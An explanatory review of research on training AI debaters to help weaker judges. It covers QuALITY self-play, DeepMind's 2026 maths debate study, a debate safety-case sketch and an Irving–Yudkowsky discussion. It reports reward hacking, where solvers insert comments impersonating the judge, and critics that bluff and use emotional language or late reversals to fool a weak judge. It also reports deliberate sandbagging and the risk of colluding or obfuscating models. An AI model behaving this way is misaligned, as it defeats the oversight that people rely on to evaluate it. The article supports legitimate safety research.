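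### Training debaters on QuALITY

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Arnesen, Rein and Michael of New York University, was the first study to show that training debaters to win makes a judge more accurate. They kept the judge fixed while the debaters trained, and they published their code. They write that the earlier training work described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* failed to show a significant increase in judge accuracy.

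The debater was Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, in a version that could read whole QuALITY stories. It first learned to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, then practised against itself. At each turn it wrote two speeches for the same side, and the researchers continued the debate from each speech to the end. A speech's score, *r*, was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end.

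The model learned from these pairs through a variant of direct preference optimization, a method that makes the better of two texts more likely. The standard method records only which text won. Here the researchers set a target for how strongly the model should prefer the first speech:

1 / (1 + e^(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

The target is 80% if the two speeches score 0.80 and 0.60, but only 53% if they score 0.62 and 0.60, so the model learns little from a near tie.

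The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which the team had trained on human verdicts from earlier studies. Without that training, it sided with a lone adviser 72% of the time, which would have made consultancy too easy for debate to beat.

On 433 questions from the hard subset, the debater's win rate against versions of itself from other stages of training rose from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). Four points is about 17 questions, too small a difference to produce that p-value if the test used only one right-or-wrong verdict per question, so it probably used more data. If the extra data were repeated verdicts on the same questions, they are weaker evidence than verdicts on new ones.

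A model trained as a lone adviser also became more persuasive. By the end of training, the judge sided with it about half the time, up from 36%, but was no more accurate. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The adviser quoted less, and 98% of the quoted text in its second speech repeated quotes from its first. When an untrained GPT-4o judged instead, the ranking of the debaters by win rate hardly changed (a correlation of 0.98), but the ranking of the advisers changed much more (0.51). The advisers seem to have learned what worked on one particular judge.

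The researchers also used the advisers to find out where debate's advantage came from.

| What the judge saw | Accuracy, averaged over training |
|---|---|
| One adviser | 68% |
| An adviser for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| An adviser for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of debate's nine points come from having a case for both answers, and at most two from the debaters reading and answering each other's arguments. Training therefore preserved the trend Khan and colleagues found with prompted debaters, that better debaters make judges more accurate, but it did not make refutation important. Since much of debate's benefit on QuALITY comes from quotations, the extra quoting alone could explain the 4-point gain. The researchers advise caution because hidden text may be a poor stand-in for a gap in reasoning ability.

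### Mathematics with a weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported a much larger experiment with nothing hidden from the judge. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was a fixed, smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The trained model started slightly below the judge's level on these problems and soon passed it.

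In the baseline, the judge read a solution and decided whether the final answer was right, and its votes became the model's reward. In the debate version, the judge also read a critique by the same model, and the critique got a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. A third version rewarded solutions that matched the answer key, to estimate how well training could go with a perfect judge.

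| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of a 4.7-point gap, but the gap is so small that this share is imprecise. The published error bounds imply a range of roughly 20% to 80%, and the true range is wider because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The answer-key figure also comes from a single run.

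Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. The solver had learned to add comments impersonating the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver did not develop these habits, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

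That stability matters more than the two extra points. The researchers found each run's peak by checking answers against the key. On a task without a key, nobody would know when to stop training, so a method that declines after its peak could end up far below it.

The team also tried simpler remedies. Having the judge compare two solutions led to faster hacking than the baseline, and making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. Debate, however, needed more training steps, partly because only half of each batch trained the solver.

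Some findings about prompted debaters did not hold after training. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, as prompted debaters do, but by the end it rarely did. The wording of its instructions also stopped mattering. The critic learned to find fault whether it was told to confirm correct solutions or to argue against them, because the reward was the same. The concession rates and prompt effects in earlier studies may therefore be of little use in predicting how trained debaters behave.

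### When the critic learns to fool the judge

The DeepMind result depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The preference for longer arguments that Khan and colleagues noticed in 2024 had been a minor problem with prompted debaters, but it was enough to ruin the result when debaters were trained. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, and all three limits worked. They think hacking the judge "is probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

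A critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. The limit also didn't make the critic honest. The critic found real gaps in solutions, but it also used capital letters and told the judge that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their work with another team's concurrent experiment, also on competition mathematics, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, and the weaker judge was Llama 3.1 8B. The critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotional language whether or not they were wrong. When it had two turns, it agreed in the first that the solution looked correct, then declared it wrong in the second, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

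A solver can still improve while its judge gets worse, because it learns from differences in reward. Suppose a judge at first accepts 60% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, and later accepts 30% and 5%. If half the solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy has fallen from 70% to 62.5%. But a correct solution is still six times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so training still favors correct solutions. If the critic wins every time, all solutions get the same reward and the solver can't learn from it.

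The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether debate training increases or reduces judge hacking. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the other team's problems were too easy for its debaters, which led the team to shorten the debaters' reasoning artificially. The experiments also differed in their judges, length limits and turn order, and nobody has tested the effect of each difference separately. The other team's published curves come from one run per protocol.

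Tricks of this kind may also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the DeepMind team used the answer key to reward the solver, it earned much more reward on training problems than on new ones, but the difference was small when a judge set the reward. The researchers attribute this to the judge having much the same weaknesses on every problem, while each problem needs somewhat different mathematics. In their survey of related work, Carro and colleagues call debate a promising way to train models but list judge exploitation as an open challenge.

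### Extra rounds and best-of-N

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found no significant benefit from extra rounds or from picking the best of four drafts, but they hoped that trained debaters would use later rounds better.

The 2026 experiment only partly supports that hope, because the solver's reply to the critic helped only with the weakened judge. The solver trained with that judge and no critic began hacking very quickly. With a critique and a reply, the weakened judge deteriorated about as slowly as the normal judge did with a critique alone, though from a lower starting point. An extra round seems to matter when the judge has to rely on the debaters, which was seldom true of the stronger judges in 2024.

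The result on drafts is harder to compare. The main benefit of debate in 2026 was that it prevented a decline during training. The 2024 study involved no training, so it could not have tested for this benefit, even if its finding that choosing among four drafts adds nothing to a judge's accuracy is correct.

The research group Arcadia Alignment has tried to make best-of-N imitate training more closely. In its 2026 experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every pair. The aim is to find the solution that holds up best against strong criticism. For example, suppose one solution scores 0.9 alone but 0.3 after its most damaging critique, while another scores 0.7 and 0.6. A solver would choose the first if it faced no critic, but the second if it faced a good one. Neither of the 2024 best-of-N studies had selected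 arguments by how well they held up against a real reply.

Choosing the solutions the judge liked best made answers to programming problems less accurate without a critic but more accurate with one. Adding a reply raised accuracy further on programming and on ARC-AGI puzzles but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs. On these 28 questions, choosing the strongest critiques was no better than using ordinary ones, within the margin of error, so a critic that only followed a prompt was good enough.

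Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that training both the solver and the critic was essential. In their preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver gave results similar to the baseline or worse. Both findings could be right. Best-of-10 selection puts little pressure on a fixed critic, while thousands of training steps give the solver time to learn the critic's blind spots. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that a trained critic may become useful only once the solver has started to exploit the prompted one. Its method also selects separately for each question, so it can't reproduce tricks that a model learns on one problem and reuses on the others.

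### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a company would have to establish before relying on debate training. Its example is a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, say by producing false results. The AI works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a report, and then the company resets the data centre.

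The argument has four steps: the model has become good at the debate game, being good at the game means being mostly honest, the model stays honest because training continues while it is in use, and the setting can tolerate the remaining errors. The last step matters because debate limits only how often the model misbehaves. If 1% of 10,000 answers are bad, that leaves 100 bad answers, which may be acceptable when each does a little damage but not when one could be disastrous.

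Buhl and colleagues discuss the mixed record briefly. They note that debate has improved accuracy when debaters had information the judge lacked, but that this "has not generalised" to settings with little or no such difference. Their case relies mainly on a theory about what training rewards, not on those experiments, so neither null results nor gains with prompted models affect it much. The theory does have to hold for real training runs, and the 2026 results are direct evidence on whether it does.

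Kenton and colleagues matched solvers and critics from different stages of training against each other. Critics stopped improving consistently after about a quarter of the run and solvers after about 40%, so play had stabilised, but perhaps short of the best possible. The critic learned to classify solutions well when it was rewarded for doing so correctly, but made slow progress when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. It could often recognise a wrong solution without being able to convince the judge that it was wrong.

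Buhl and colleagues worry more about a model that deliberately avoids strong arguments during training so that they are never reinforced. They call for guarantees against this but say nobody yet knows how to provide them. The DeepMind team tested a mild version of the problem by instructing the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, sometimes revealing that it was "supposed to give a wrong answer", but training brought its accuracy back to about the normal peak. This is encouraging for models that follow a bad instruction, but a model with hidden aims of its own might respond differently, and two such models could collude to fool the judge.

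The second step fits the new evidence poorly, because the sketch requires a game in which both debaters are honest when they play their best. DeepMind's critic bluffed and exaggerated, and the team accepts this, comparing the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the client's case regardless of guilt. The results could support the weaker claim that the solver's first answer becomes honest even if the critic doesn't, but they don't establish it. About a quarter of the solver's answers were wrong at its peak, and checking only the final answer can't distinguish an honest mistake from an attempt to deceive.

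These training experiments also didn't test a theoretical obstacle to debate, which is that a dishonest debater may give an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither side can find in any reasonable amount of computation. Buhl and colleagues had in mind a new protocol intended to make such arguments lose, prover-estimator debate, in which one model breaks its claim into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models under this protocol and describe the result as incentive misalignment, even though they had matched the rewards carefully to the theory. Irving, a co-author of both the 2018 proposal and the safety-case sketch, has written that later oversight experiments were too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. If he is right, the absence of these arguments from the published transcripts is little evidence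 that the problem has gone away.

The sketch concludes that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind, but that gradual improvements could make such arguments much stronger.

### Irving and Yudkowsky

Geoffrey Irving defended the broader programme in August 2026 in a 90-minute public discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the field's best-known pessimists. Irving had left the UK AI Security Institute to become chief scientist of a new organisation, Resolution. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), each man began by stating beliefs he expected the other to reject, and the other raised a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the alignment of AI far more capable than people, to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions", and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

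Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions as well as methods, so a better score on mathematics wouldn't refute it. The training experiments give it some support. DeepMind's researchers used an answer key to discover that the critic was ruining their early runs, then found by trial and error that a word limit fixed the problem. A company training a model to do open-ended research would have no answer key and might not notice the same failure.

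The case for Irving's optimism is that the sketch he co-wrote has a much more modest aim than controlling an arbitrarily powerful AI. It covers a system only slightly better than people, on questions without value judgements, in a setting where some mistakes are tolerable. Within those limits, a method can be useful if it delays reward hacking without eliminating it, and the 2026 experiment showed such a delay with a judge weaker than the model it supervised.

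Kenton and colleagues plan to extend debate training to tasks without clear answers, and suggest that a stronger model not involved in the training could replace the answer key. This would test both views more directly if the team fixed the word limits and other rules in advance and looked at the stronger model's verdicts only after training.
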